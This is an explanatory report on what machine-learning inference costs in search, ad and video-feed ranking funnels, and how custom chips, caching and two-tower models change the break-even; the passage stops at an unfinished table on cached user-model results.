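# What machine-learning predictions cost in search, advertising and video feeds, and how custom chips such as Google's TPU change that cost

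## How search, ads and video feeds choose what to show

Search engines, advertising systems and video feeds use trained machine-learning models to decide what to show each person. When someone types a search, opens a page or refreshes a feed, the platform receives a request and has well under a second to pick a handful of items from as many as billions. Each item it could show, whether an ad, a video or a web page, is called a candidate. For the candidates that pass earlier rounds of selection, a model computes a number, usually the probability that this person will click, watch or buy, and the platform sorts them largely by that number.

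Building such a model and using it are separate jobs. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the predictions fit a record of past behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to get a prediction. Training happens on the company's own schedule, while inference happens on every request, with a person waiting. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, an account of ad ranking at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put the load on the production ranker at trillions of requests a day. (That probably counts calls to the model. Page loads by a few billion users would hardly reach it.)

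### The ranking funnel

Running the most accurate model on every candidate would take far too much computing, so platforms run several models in sequence, starting with the ones that need the least computing. Engineers call this a ranking funnel. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, a 2025 conference paper by Coburn, Tang and colleagues, gives unusually concrete figures for the typical size of each stage in Meta's funnel. In these figures, an operation is a single multiplication or addition.

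| Stage | Candidates scored | Operations per candidate | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | about 1 million | 0.001 to 0.01 billion | 50–100 GB |
| Early-stage ranking | about 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 billion | 100–300 GB |
| Late-stage ranking | about 100 | 0.2 to 2 billion | 100–300 GB |

Suppose a million ads could fill a slot in someone's Facebook feed. The retrieval model uses between one and ten million operations on each ad and keeps the most promising 10,000 or so. An early-stage model uses about ten times as many operations on each remaining ad and keeps a hundred or a few hundred. The late-stage model then uses up to 2 billion operations per ad, and its scores determine what the person sees. These counts are best taken as orders of magnitude, because the paper's text is less exact than its table and allows retrieval to keep as many as 100,000 ads.

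For each candidate, the late-stage model does between 20 and 2,000 times as much arithmetic as the retrieval model, so the number of candidates affects the cost as much as the size of the model does. The funnel also reduces quality, because when the retrieval model underrates a good ad, it drops the ad before any later model can correct the mistake.

The stages also place different demands on hardware. Coburn and colleagues found that retrieval can spend much of its time preparing inputs and moving data between chips. Early-stage ranking tends to run short of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Meta has put its extra computation into the late stage because accuracy matters most there, though its late-stage models still differ in complexity and size by a factor of more than 60.

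Meta's funnel used to be simpler. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described two steps, filtering and ranking, that cut thousands of posts to the top few tens. The filter was often a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

### Why a better prediction earns money

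Advertisers on search engines and social networks commonly pay per click, and the platform sells each slot by auction. When the search company GoTo introduced these auctions in 1998, it ranked ads purely by bid, as *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Management in Sponsored Search* (2018) recounts. But a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, so search engines began scoring each ad by multiplying its bid by its predicted click rate. The ad with the highest score wins the slot.

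*Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auction* (2023) describes the standard pricing rule, under which the winning advertiser pays only if a user clicks its ad. The price is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted click rate, which is the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up.

Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 for an ad with a predicted 3% chance of a click, so its score is 6 cents. Advertiser B bids $4.00 for an ad with a 1% chance, so its score is 4 cents. A wins with half the bid because its ad is more likely to be clicked, and pays 4 cents divided by 0.03, or $1.33 a click. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021) gives expected revenue as click rate times price per click, so the platform can expect 4 cents each time it shows the ad, or $40 per thousand showings.

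If the model wrongly predicts a 1% click rate for A, A's score drops to 2 cents and B wins the slot at a price of $2.00 a click. But people click B only 1% of the time, so the platform earns $20 per thousand showings instead of $40, and viewers see an ad that interests them less.

Greater accuracy does not raise revenue in every auction, though. If the model had put A at 2.5%, A would still have won but would have paid $1.60 a click, with the extra money going to the platform. In the simple version of the auction, accurate click rates guarantee that the slot goes to the ad for which it is worth most. Platforms therefore also calibrate their models, adjusting the predictions until they match observed click rates on average. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta uses the calibrated probabilities both to rank ads and to price them.

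Real auctions add more terms. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors, including the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, and the context of the search. Google calculates Ad Rank twice for every search, once to decide whether an ad can appear and again to decide its position. Facebook's bidding guide describes a score that multiplies the bid by the estimated rate of the action the advertiser wants, then adds a "user value" for the quality of the experience. That action may be a purchase or a sign-up, which the industry calls a conversion. In the usual form of the prediction task, described in *From Language to Behavior* (2026), the system pairs one user's history and context with each of N candidate ads and predicts a probability of conversion for every pair.

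### Video feeds and search results

Nobody bids to place ordinary videos in a feed, so the platform has to decide what counts as a good outcome. YouTube has changed its measure more than once. It started with clicks, then added watch time in 2012 because people were clicking on videos they soon abandoned. Views immediately fell 20%, according to YouTube's own history. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Few people answer surveys, so it trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube's help page now lists two goals: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and their long-term satisfaction.

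Recommendation systems still narrow the choices in stages. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages at YouTube. One system generates a short list of candidates, and a large model then predicts several behaviours for each, such as how likely the person is to click and how long they will watch. A ranking step merges the predictions into one score, and a final pass adjusts the list for variety and similar goals. According to the paper, most companies, including Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, merge the predictions with a hand-designed formula, typically a weighted sum with tuned weights.

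YouTube replaced its formula for merging behaviour predictions with a small trained model. For each video, the model estimates how likely the viewer is to click it rather than leave the page, and multiplies that probability by how much more satisfaction a click is expected to bring than leaving. It has only about ten thousand parameters and takes little compute to run. Most of the compute goes to the earlier model that makes the behaviour predictions for all the candidate videos.

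Search differs because the person has said what they want. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages, of which thousands or sometimes millions might match a query. The system first uses the words of the query to narrow the index, and this step removes the most pages. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president of search, testified at the US government's antitrust trial in 2023 that Google keeps a list, for each word, of the pages that contain it. The system reads only part of each list because the lists are too long, which leaves tens of thousands of pages. It then combines signals for topic, location and the standing of the page into a score and keeps "the top few hundred", according to Nayak's remarks quoted in the trade publication Search Engine Land.

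Google applies deep learning late in the ranking process. According to the trial transcript, *USA v Google* (2023), RankBrain, one of Google's three main deep-learning models for ranking, processes only the top 20 or 30 documents and may adjust their scores. Nayak, a senior Google executive, agreed under oath that RankBrain's expense was part of the reason for running it so late, and that it was too expensive to run on hundreds or thousands of results. Search Engine Land's *Google may be about to widen the SEO playing field* reproduces the exchange. His testimony is very direct evidence that the cost of inference limits what a search engine does, but it is three years old, and Google may now run RankBrain on more documents.

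Search still narrows its results in stages. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in a 2026 interview that methods using very little computation cut the candidates to about 30,000 documents, and heavier methods then refine that list to the final ten. According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Jeff Dean*, he expects language-model systems that write an answer instead of listing links to narrow the candidates in much the same way.

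A search engine also runs an ad auction beside its results. Google's *The ad auction* describes the same order of work, in which the system finds ads whose keywords match the query, throws out the ineligible ones, and then ranks the rest. Patel and Ahmad (2023) reported in *Peeling The Onion's Layers* that 80% of Google searches over the previous four years had no ads at the top of the page.

### What a recommendation model computes

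The models that score ads, posts and videos are structured very differently from language models. In the standard design at Facebook, described by Gupta and colleagues, some inputs are quantities, such as a user's age. The rest are categories with a huge number of possible values, such as which pages the user has liked, which advertiser placed the ad and what type of device the user has. Arithmetic on a raw ID number would be meaningless, so the model keeps embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for every user, page or ad. To score a candidate, the model looks up the rows it needs and adds them into a single list of typically 32 or 64 numbers.

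Meanwhile, the numerical inputs pass through layers of matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of learned weights and sums the products, so every output depends on every input. The model then joins the two streams and passes them through more such layers to produce one number, the predicted click rate.

Embedding tables are very large but need almost no arithmetic. They make up 90% of the size of the Meta models that Coburn and colleagues listed, so a 200 GB model would hold about 180 GB of tables. Gupta and colleagues measured about 0.25 operations per byte fetched for table lookups and 18 for the matrix layers. The lookups also read memory in an unpredictable order, so a processor cannot fetch the next row in advance. A chip that only multiplies matrices faster will speed up the matrix layers but not the table lookups, which are limited by memory.

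### Models that read a history

Adding rows together loses the order of events. Someone who looked at tents and then bought one gets the same sum as someone who bought a tent and is now looking for another. Newer models keep the order by treating a person's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words in a sentence. They process the sequence with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which learns how much weight to give each event.

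Longer histories give better predictions but require more computation. Meta's sequence model HSTU takes about 10 billion operations per request for retrieval and 80 billion for ranking, and the models occupy one and two terabytes respectively. Coburn and colleagues call this a ten- to hundredfold increase per request over the most demanding recommendation models. That increase is hard to reconcile with their own table, where a hundred candidates at 2 billion operations each would take 200 billion. It makes more sense if they compared a whole HSTU request with a single candidate.

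Several companies split the work between two models. In the system that Xiong and colleagues built, the model that runs during the request reads only about 400 recent events of each type. A larger model, with more than 45 times as much sequence arithmetic, reads thousands of events in the background. It runs when the person does something significant, usually a purchase or other conversion, and stores a summary of 2,048 numbers that the live model looks up later. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the live model is trained on deliberately outdated summaries because the stored summary always lags a little in production. The background model also runs before the candidate ads are known, so it has to summarise the person in general terms.

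### Deadlines, batches and chips

All of this has to finish on time. A service with a good average response time can still keep many people waiting, so operators set a limit on the 99th-percentile latency, the response time that 99 of every 100 requests beat. For one of Meta's most important ad models, the limit is 100 milliseconds. Gupta and colleagues note that when a scoring job overruns, the system cuts it off and the person gets worse recommendations. Meta's background model is appealing because its users saw no measurable change in 99th-percentile latency. The live ranker only had to look up one more stored result.

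A chip is most efficient when it computes many predictions together, as a batch, because it can load the weights once and use them for the whole batch. But a bigger batch takes longer to finish, and requests may have to wait for it to fill, which makes deadlines harder to meet. Ranking suits batching better than most tasks because each request already has hundreds of candidates to score. Two of the simpler models in Meta's paper run in batches of 512 and about 4,000.

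A CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, can run any program but has only a few dozen cores for arithmetic. Facebook still ran its recommendation inference on CPUs in 2019. A GPU, originally designed for graphics, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits matrix multiplication. An accelerator is any chip that runs neural networks faster or more cheaply than a CPU, including GPUs and the custom chips that large companies design around their own models. Google has used its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, since 2015, and Meta has the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, or MTIA. A custom chip gives up some generality to lower the cost of its owner's most common work. Meta tuned its second-generation chip for recommendation inference and still uses GPUs for models that do not fit it.

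Buyers compare such chips by performance per total cost of ownership, the work done for each dollar spent buying, powering, cooling and housing the hardware over its life. This ratio depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work over time. Traffic varies through the day, and Meta has to keep substantial spare capacity for the peaks, so many of its chips are partly idle much of the time.

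## What one query costs

A platform buys chips up front and then uses them for years to answer queries that each earn a small amount of money. To compare the cost of the chips with that income, it needs a cost per query, which is a chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) divided by the number of queries the chip answers over its working life.

### Total cost of ownership

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the purchase price plus running costs, usually over three or four years. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of inference, gives a worked example for one GPU. The GPU costs 120,000 yuan (about $16,900) and lasts three years, so the purchase comes to $0.64 an hour. It draws 0.4 kilowatts, multiplied by 1.5 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. At one yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $0.08 an hour. Maintenance, at 3% of the purchase price a year, adds $0.06.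 The total is $0.78 an hour, about four-fifths of which is the purchase price.

That covers only the chip, which also needs a server, a network, a rack and a cooled building. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, point out that networking, cooling and power equipment often cost as much as the chips. Adding an equal amount for that equipment would raise the GPU's cost to about $1.40 an hour. In most data centres the racks and equipment also cost more than the electricity. A rack can deliver only a limited amount of power, so it can hold more low-power chips, which lowers the rack cost per chip as well as the electricity bill.

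A cheaper chip can cost more per query if it is slow. Kim and colleagues compare systems by the cost of handling the same traffic. Suppose server A costs half as much as server B but answers 60% as many queries, so the platform needs five of A for every three of B. Suppose also that the infrastructure for each server, of either kind, costs as much as one B server. If the price of a B server is one unit, three B servers with their infrastructure cost 6 units, and five A servers with theirs cost 7.5. A is therefore 25% more expensive, and it would have to answer more than 75% as many queries as B to be cheaper.

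Jensen Huang, chief executive of the GPU maker Nvidia, has said that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. In this model, that is true only for servers with less than half the throughput of Nvidia's. The model also assumes that both kinds of server need the same power and space, which overstates the cost of using low-power chips.

### From cost per hour to cost per query

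With the TCO in hand, the formula is short:

cost per query = (TCO ÷ lifetime in seconds) ÷ (queries per second within the latency limit × utilisation)

Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour and can answer 100 queries a second within the time limit. If it is always busy, a million queries cost $2.78.

The formula uses fewer queries per second than the chip's maximum because batches have to stay small enough to meet the latency limit. Better software can raise the usable rate. One of Meta's ad models had a 99th-percentile latency of 99 milliseconds against a limit of 100, so its chips could take no more traffic even though they were often idle. Coburn and colleagues found that work on one request sometimes waited behind work on the next. Engineers merged two kinds of table lookup into a single job, which cut the latency to 86 milliseconds and raised throughput significantly, lowering the cost per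 query without changing the chip or the model.

The cost per query also depends on which queries are counted. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) divides total cost of ownership by the number of valid inferences. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on inference spread across many owners' machines, counts only requests that finish correctly and on time. The second rule is better for ranking because a platform that cuts off a late scoring job has still paid for the computing.

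### Paying for the daily peak

Suppose a service needs 1,000 chips at eight in the evening but 400 on average over the day. The owner pays for all 1,000 around the clock, so utilisation is 40% and each query costs 2.5 times as much as it would on chips that were always busy. In practice the multiple is slightly lower because idle chips use less electricity, but with the costs in *Beyond Benchmarks* it would still be about 2.35 if they used none.

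Few services could reach full utilisation even at peak. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021), a Google paper on automated chip design, lists other reasons for spare capacity: faster responses, sudden spikes, failures and expected growth in users. Actual utilisation figures are highly confidential, so outsiders estimating a platform's cost per query usually have to guess them, and the guess can easily change the estimate by a factor of two.

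Chip size matters too. Meta assigns whole chips to each model, and 24 of its MTIA chips do about as much work as eight GPUs. A small model that needs a third of a GPU at its busiest would occupy a whole GPU but only one MTIA chip. Coburn and colleagues give this as one reason MTIA did better in production than in tests that replayed recorded traffic.

An extra query at four in the morning costs little more than its electricity, because it runs on idle chips the platform has already paid for. At the evening peak, serving an extra query means buying more hardware. *DICOMPUTE* recommends reporting both the full cost and the incremental cost, and never mixing them in one comparison. A company that counted only electricity for its own chips but the full hourly price for a rented GPU would make its own chips look far cheaper than they are.

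### The funnel, worked through

The example below gives a rough estimate of what one request costs, based on the sizes of the stages in Meta's funnel. It uses a value from within each range in Coburn and colleagues' table and assumes a chip that sustains 60 trillion operations a second, costs $1 an hour and is always busy.

| Stage | Candidates | Operations per candidate | Total operations | Cost in cents |
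|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1,000,000 | 0.005 billion | 5 trillion | 0.0023 |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 0.05 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.0002 |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 1 billion | 0.1 trillion | 0.00005 |
| Whole funnel | | | 5.6 trillion | 0.0026 |
| Final model on every candidate | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 trillion | 0.46 |

Scoring every candidate with the final model would take about 180 times as much arithmetic as the funnel. At an assumed 10 billion requests a day, that would raise the cost from $260,000 to $46 million a day. The chip would also need almost 17 seconds for one request, so finishing within 100 milliseconds would take about 170 chips working on it at once.

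Retrieval takes almost 90% of the funnel's arithmetic, and the final model takes under 2%. Making the final model ten times larger would add only 16% to the total, as would running it on 1,000 candidates instead of 100.

The funnel takes 1.1 trillion operations with the lowest values in Meta's ranges and 11.2 trillion with the highest.

Meta's second-generation chip, MTIA 2i, has a peak of 177 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, so the assumed 60 trillion is about a third of its peak. Chips rarely reach their peak. Kim and colleagues measured Nvidia's H100 at between 11% and 59% of its peak on plain matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, depending on the size of the matrices. Intel's Gaudi 2 reached between 43% and 95%, so comparing the two chips by peak speed alone would mislead a buyer. Whole models often do worse than plain multiplication. Zhang and colleagues put the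 third-generation TPU at 14% of peak on a large image-recognition model. A third of peak is probably a fair guess for a well-tuned ranking model and probably too high for a new one.

The largest omission is memory traffic. At 60 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one retrieval candidate takes 83 billionths of a second. In that time MTIA 2i can read about 17 kilobytes from its main memory, or roughly 130 rows of an embedding table if each row holds 64 two-byte numbers. If the model needs more rows than that for each candidate, the chip has to wait for memory, and the query costs more than an estimate based on arithmetic alone. Keeping popular rows in fast memory on the chip reduces the wait, and Coburn and colleagues served 40% to 60% of lookups that way.

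The example also omits the costs of the ordinary processors that prepare the inputs, the traffic between machines, and training the models. It assumes the chips are always busy, which no real chip is. At 40% utilisation, the funnel costs 0.0065 cents per request instead of 0.0026.

### When a larger model pays

A platform should use a larger model if the model raises the margin per query by more than it raises the cost per query. Margin here means the revenue from a query minus what the platform pays out to earn it, such as a share for the site that shows the ad.

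In the funnel example, a final model ten times larger adds 0.9 trillion operations per request, which cost 0.0004 cents on chips that are always busy and 0.001 cents at 40% utilisation. If a request earns an assumed margin of one cent, the larger model needs to raise the margin by only 0.1% to pay for itself. Running the same final model on all million candidates would cost about 1.2 cents at 40% utilisation, which is more than the entire margin, so no plausible gain in accuracy would justify it. The same comparison of added cost with added margin applies to the number of candidates. Google ran RankBrain on only the top 20 or 30 documents, apparently because it judged that scoring more was not worth the expense.

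The cost in the rule is much easier to estimate than the margin. Platforms measure the gain with live A/B tests, and detecting a gain of 0.1% takes a very large test. Revenue per search also varies widely. If a larger model runs on every search, the platform has to recover most of its cost from the minority of searches with ads at the top of the page.

Delay can cancel the gain. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a 500-millisecond delay cut revenue per user by 1.2%. If the loss were proportional, a model that added 50 milliseconds would lose about 0.12%, slightly more than the 0.1% that the larger ranker needed to earn. The effect of short delays may well not be proportional, but the chip cost does not include any revenue lost to them.

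The cost of a query depends on whether the platform counts full or incremental cost. A platform that is short of chips should count what they could earn on another task, which may be far more than $1 an hour. When chips would otherwise sit idle at night, running a larger model costs little more than the electricity.

### When designing a chip pays

A platform can use similar arithmetic to decide whether to design its own chip. It pays a large fixed cost before it has a working chip. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) divide that cost into engineers' pay, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, packaging, and masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print circuits on silicon. In return, the platform saves money on the same work with every accelerator it replaces.

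break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ (TCO of one existing accelerator × share saved)

Assume that the fixed cost is $500 million, each existing accelerator has a TCO of $40,000, and the new chip saves 44%. The company then saves $17,600 for each accelerator it would otherwise have bought, and breaks even after replacing about 28,000 of them. If each new chip does only about a third of a GPU's work, as Meta's does, the company would have to make about 85,000 chips to break even.

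The assumptions are at least plausible. Industry sources gave Reuters the $500 million figure for one version of an ambitious chip, in a 2025 story that Republic World (2025) carried, and they thought that software and surrounding hardware could double it. The 44% is the average saving that Meta reports for MTIA 2i against GPUs. The $40,000 is a round number, equal to $1.14 an hour over four years. The break-even moves a long way when the assumptions change:

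| Assumed saving | Break-even at $500 million | Break-even at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62,500 accelerators | 125,000 accelerators |
| 44% | 28,400 accelerators | 56,800 accelerators |
| 60% | 20,800 accelerators | 41,700 accelerators |

Zhang and colleagues reached a far lower figure, between 2,164 and 3,534 accelerators, mostly because they assumed a lower fixed cost. They used 65 engineer-years, the average of a small research chip and Tesla's self-driving chip. At $396,000 a year, that is only $26 million before masks and licences. Coburn and colleagues thank "hundreds of contributors" to MTIA 2i, so 65 engineer-years looks much too low for a chip that has to run a large platform's models. The savings in the Google paper also came from simulated chips, with power draw used as a proxy for cost, and the paper presents the whole calculation as hypothetical.

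Their point about volume does not depend on those numbers, though. Replacing 8,000 accelerators with chips that have 1.5 times the performance per TCO saves more than replacing 2,000 with chips that are 100 times better. The first replacement saves a third of the cost of 8,000 accelerators, which is the cost of about 2,700. The second saves 99% of the cost of 2,000, and no chip could save more than the full cost of those 2,000.

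Designing one chip for many models usually makes sense, even at some loss of efficiency. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, chips tuned separately for each of five models averaged 2.8 times the performance per watt of a third-generation TPU. A single design for all five reached 2.4 times, and a platform could buy it in far greater numbers.

*Moonwalk* gives a "two-for-two" rule of thumb, under which a custom chip at least breaks even if the work's existing TCO is more than twice the chip's fixed cost and the chip at least halves the cost of the work. Khazraee and colleagues thought the halving was the easy part, since most accelerators in the academic literature beat ordinary processors by several orders of magnitude. They saw the fixed cost as the main obstacle and suggested using older manufacturing processes, because a set of masks cost $5.7 million at 16 nanometres and $1.25 million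 at 40. Halving the cost is harder now because custom chips compete with GPUs that their makers have spent years improving for neural networks, and Meta's saving was only 44%. At that rate, the work has to cost more than $1.1 billion on existing hardware for a $500 million design to break even.

Few companies have that much of one kind of work. The funnel example, at 10 billion requests a day and 40% utilisation, needs about 27,000 chips, just short of the break-even volume. A platform a tenth of that size would save about $48 million, against a design cost of $500 million. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants 10 gigawatts of computing to run on its own chips by 2029. Assuming each accelerator needs 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 5 to 10 million accelerators,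 and a $500 million design would cost $50 to $100 for each one.

### Why the break-even moves

A chip takes years to pay for itself, and the models can change before it does. One of Meta's main ad models grew from 140 million to 940 million operations per candidate in the eight months it took engineers to move it to MTIA 2i. Meta also designed the chip before ChatGPT set off the boom in language models, and in Coburn and colleagues' tests it could not generate text fast enough for users. Assuming a quarter of the expected work moved to models that the new chip could not run, the company would have to plan for about 38,000 accelerators instead of 28,000 to recover the same $500 million. This risk is real but easy to overstate for ranking, because MTIA 2i handled more complex ranking models than its designers had expected, including some that Meta developed after the design was final.

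Custom chips can also arrive late, while GPUs keep improving. Suppose GPUs do 30% more work per dollar each year. After a one-year delay, work that used to cost $40,000 on GPUs costs $30,800, while the custom chip still does it for $22,400. The saving per accelerator drops from $17,600 to $8,400, and the break-even volume doubles to about 60,000.

Delays are common because the factory work alone is slow. Sending a finished design to the factory typically takes about six months and costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. If the first chips do not work, the company has to find the fault and pay again.

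Chip development may be getting faster. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, put the development cycle of OpenAI's first chip at nine months. But in February 2025, 16 months before OpenAI unveiled the chip, Reuters described a 40-person team close to finishing a first design, so the nine months probably cover only part of the work.

The formula also counts software as a one-time expense, though engineers have to keep adapting it as models change. Meta released 23 updates to MTIA 2i's low-level software in 2024, and Coburn and colleagues describe support for its many smaller models as a continuing challenge. If 200 engineers maintained the software for four years at Zhang and colleagues' rate, they would add about $317 million to the fixed cost and raise the break-even volume from 28,000 accelerators to about 46,000. GPU buyers share that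 expense with one another. The next generation of the chip also needs its own design budget.

The formula also leaves out some benefits. A cheaper chip can make it worthwhile to run models that would cost too much on GPUs, and the extra margin from those models helps cover the design cost. Demand may also grow after the company commits to a design, as it did at Facebook, where the need for inference servers rose 3.5 times in less than two years. Meta gives unpredictable GPU supplies as a second reason for building its own chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Axios that companies that want to lead in AI should not depend on another firm's GPUs, but Broadcom makes money by helping such companies design their own chips.

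## Cached results, rules and small models as alternatives

A platform can also cut its costs by running the large model less often. It can reuse earlier results, store part of the calculation, write a rule by hand, or train a small model to copy the large one. Each method loses some accuracy, usually on rare or fast-changing requests.

### Storing whole results

When two people type the same search, the engine can compute the results once, keep them in memory and send the second person a copy. The store is a cache, and the share of requests it can answer is the cache hit rate. Every request pays for a lookup, and the requests that miss also pay for the model:

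cost per request = lookup cost + (1 − hit rate) × model cost

If a lookup costs a twentieth as much as running the model, a cache with a 50% hit rate cuts the cost per request by 45%.

Adding memory can raise a cache's hit rate only up to a limit, because the first search for any query always misses. Suppose an engine receives ten searches: four for "weather", two for "football scores" and four for queries that nobody repeats. Those are six different queries, so at least six searches miss and the hit rate cannot exceed 40%. Real traffic is similar, with a few queries that people repeat constantly and many that appear just once (Cambazoglu et al., 2010). Published estimates put the limit for web search at 50% to 70%.

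Google's own hit rates were similar or lower. *Building Software Systems at Google and Lessons Learned* (Dean, 2010) gives a typical range of 30% to 60%, depending on the mix of queries, how often Google updated its index and how much it personalised results. Caching saved a larger share of the computation than the hit rate, because popular queries tend to contain common words that match many pages and so take more computation to answer. A few cache machines did the work of hundreds or thousands of others. These 2010 figures predate Google's use of neural networks in ranking.

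Google has also published the share of daily queries that it has never seen before, which was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that John Mueller of Google later said it was still around 15%, although he had thought AI search might push it up. The share of queries that a cache cannot answer must be higher than 15%, because a query last typed three years ago is not new to Google but has no usable stored answer.

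Personalisation lowers a cache's hit rate further. A 2014 Google newsletter, which lawyers read out at the antitrust trial, used the query "Norton Pub" as an example. People on desktop computers wanted the publisher Norton, people on phones wanted a pub, and the right pub depended on the city. A cache must store a separate answer for each case, so each answer gets fewer repeat requests.

Stored answers also go out of date. When the engine updates its index and clears the cache, nearly every query goes to the main servers at once, and Dean warned of a large jump in delay and a drop in capacity. The engine needs spare servers or a way to refill the cache gradually, so caching may save less hardware than the hit rate suggests.

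An engine can instead cache the lists of pages that contain each word. *The Impact of Caching on Search Engines* (Baeza-Yates, Gionis and colleagues, 2007) compared the two methods on a year of real queries and found higher hit rates for the word lists, because new queries mostly consist of old words. The miss rate fell as low as 12%, according to passages quoted in the blog post *Caching and search engine performance* (2007). But a hit saves less work, since the engine still has to combine the lists and rank the pages. The post points out that the machines holding the cache could hold more of the index instead, which would make every query faster, so an engine should compare the two uses before adding more cache.

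Feeds and shopping sites can do much better because they know who will make the next request and can prepare for it. *PI2I* (2026) describes such a system at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. When a shopper opens a product page, the system starts computing new recommendations in the background and stores them within 200 milliseconds. More than 95% of the time, stored results are ready for the next request, and the system retrieves them in 5 milliseconds. Storing results mostly saves the shopper time, because Taobao still runs the model after every such click.

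Kuaishou's system picked more videos per request than the app would show and cached the extras. At busy times, when traffic could pass 400,000 requests a second, it showed people the cached videos instead of running the models again, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). This lowered the evening peak in computing load, so Kuaishou needed fewer chips, but people got the stalest recommendations when most of them were watching.

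### How a cheaper chip changes the break-even

A cache saves money if its hit rate is higher than the cost of a lookup divided by the cost of running the model. A chip that makes the model cheaper to run therefore raises the hit rate the cache needs.

In the funnel example, a request costs 0.0065 cents at 40% utilisation. If a cache lookup costs 0.0005 cents, including the memory that holds the results, the cache breaks even at a hit rate of 8%. If a new chip cuts the model cost by 44%, Meta's average saving, the break-even hit rate rises to 14%. Google's old caches had hit rates well above both figures.

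The result changes if stale answers earn less. Suppose a request earns a margin of one cent and a stored answer earns 0.3% less than a fresh one, so every hit loses 0.003 cents. The platform has to subtract that loss from the model cost it saves:

break-even hit rate = lookup cost ÷ (model cost − loss per hit)

| | Existing chip | Chip that costs 44% less per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per request | 0.0065 cents | 0.0036 cents |
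| Break-even hit rate if stored answers are as good as fresh ones | 8% | 14% |
| Break-even hit rate if each stored answer loses 0.003 cents | 14% | 78% |

At 10 billion requests a day and a 50% hit rate, the cache would save about $125,000 a day on the existing chip and lose about $18,000 a day on the new one. If the model cost fell below 0.003 cents, the cache would lose money at any hit rate. The loss from stale answers matters far more here than the lookup cost and is harder to measure.

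A live test at Kuaishou helps to estimate how much viewing time the company loses by serving cached results. Engineers used OneRec, a new model that replaces the separate ranking stages, for a quarter of the requests that the cache had been answering. For 1% of traffic, they switched the cache off and ran the old models on every request. OneRec raised time spent in the main app by 0.54% compared with the old system, but by only 0.20% compared with the old system without its cache. In Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the gains were 1.24% and 0.55%. The differences suggest that fresh results alone increased viewing time by about 0.3% in the main app and 0.7% in Lite. This is a rough estimate from a small group. The percentage loss on requests answered from the cache must have been larger, since the cache answered only some of the requests.

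Kuaishou had kept the cache because running the old models on every request would have required far more hardware. It could drop the cache for part of its traffic once OneRec lowered the cost of each request, which the report attributes to a simpler pipeline and better use of the chips. The saving came from the model and software, but a new chip that lowered the cost per request could also reduce the need for a cache.

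Platforms may still use caches after chips get cheaper, because they could spend the savings on a larger model. In the example, a model 1.8 times as large would bring the break-even hit rate back to 14%.

### Storing part of the calculation

In a two-tower model, one half reads only the request and the other reads only the candidate. Each half produces a list of numbers, called a representation, and the score measures how closely the two lists match. The platform can run the candidate half in advance because it does not depend on the request.

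Encoding 100 million ads with a model that needs a billion operations per ad would take the example chip about 28 minutes and cost 46 cents. Comparing a request with an ad, each encoded as 64 numbers, then takes about 128 operations. Comparing the request with a million ads would take 128 million operations, against 5 trillion for the retrieval stage in the funnel example. A nearest-neighbour index reduces the work further by grouping ads with similar encodings, so the system checks only the most promising groups.

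Google uses this method in search. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Nayak described a system called RankEmbed BERT that maps queries and pages into the same space and retrieves the pages closest to the query. It helped most with rare queries, where a page may answer the question without using the same words. Nayak agreed under cross-examination that the traditional word index still finds most of the pages and RankEmbed adds a few more.

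The weakness of a two-tower model is that it represents each page with one list of numbers, computed before anyone enters a query. That list has to serve every possible query, and the model never processes the query and the page together. Platforms therefore use two-tower models mainly to find candidates, then set the final order with a model that processes both together.

Platforms can also store the user model's results, because people make several requests in quick succession. In *ERCache*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that 52% of consecutive runs of the user model in Meta's ad system came within a minute of each other, and 76% within ten minutes. They stored each result for a fixed time and measured how the time limit affected the hit rate and the accuracy of the ad predictions.

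| Maximum age of stored result | Hit rate | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
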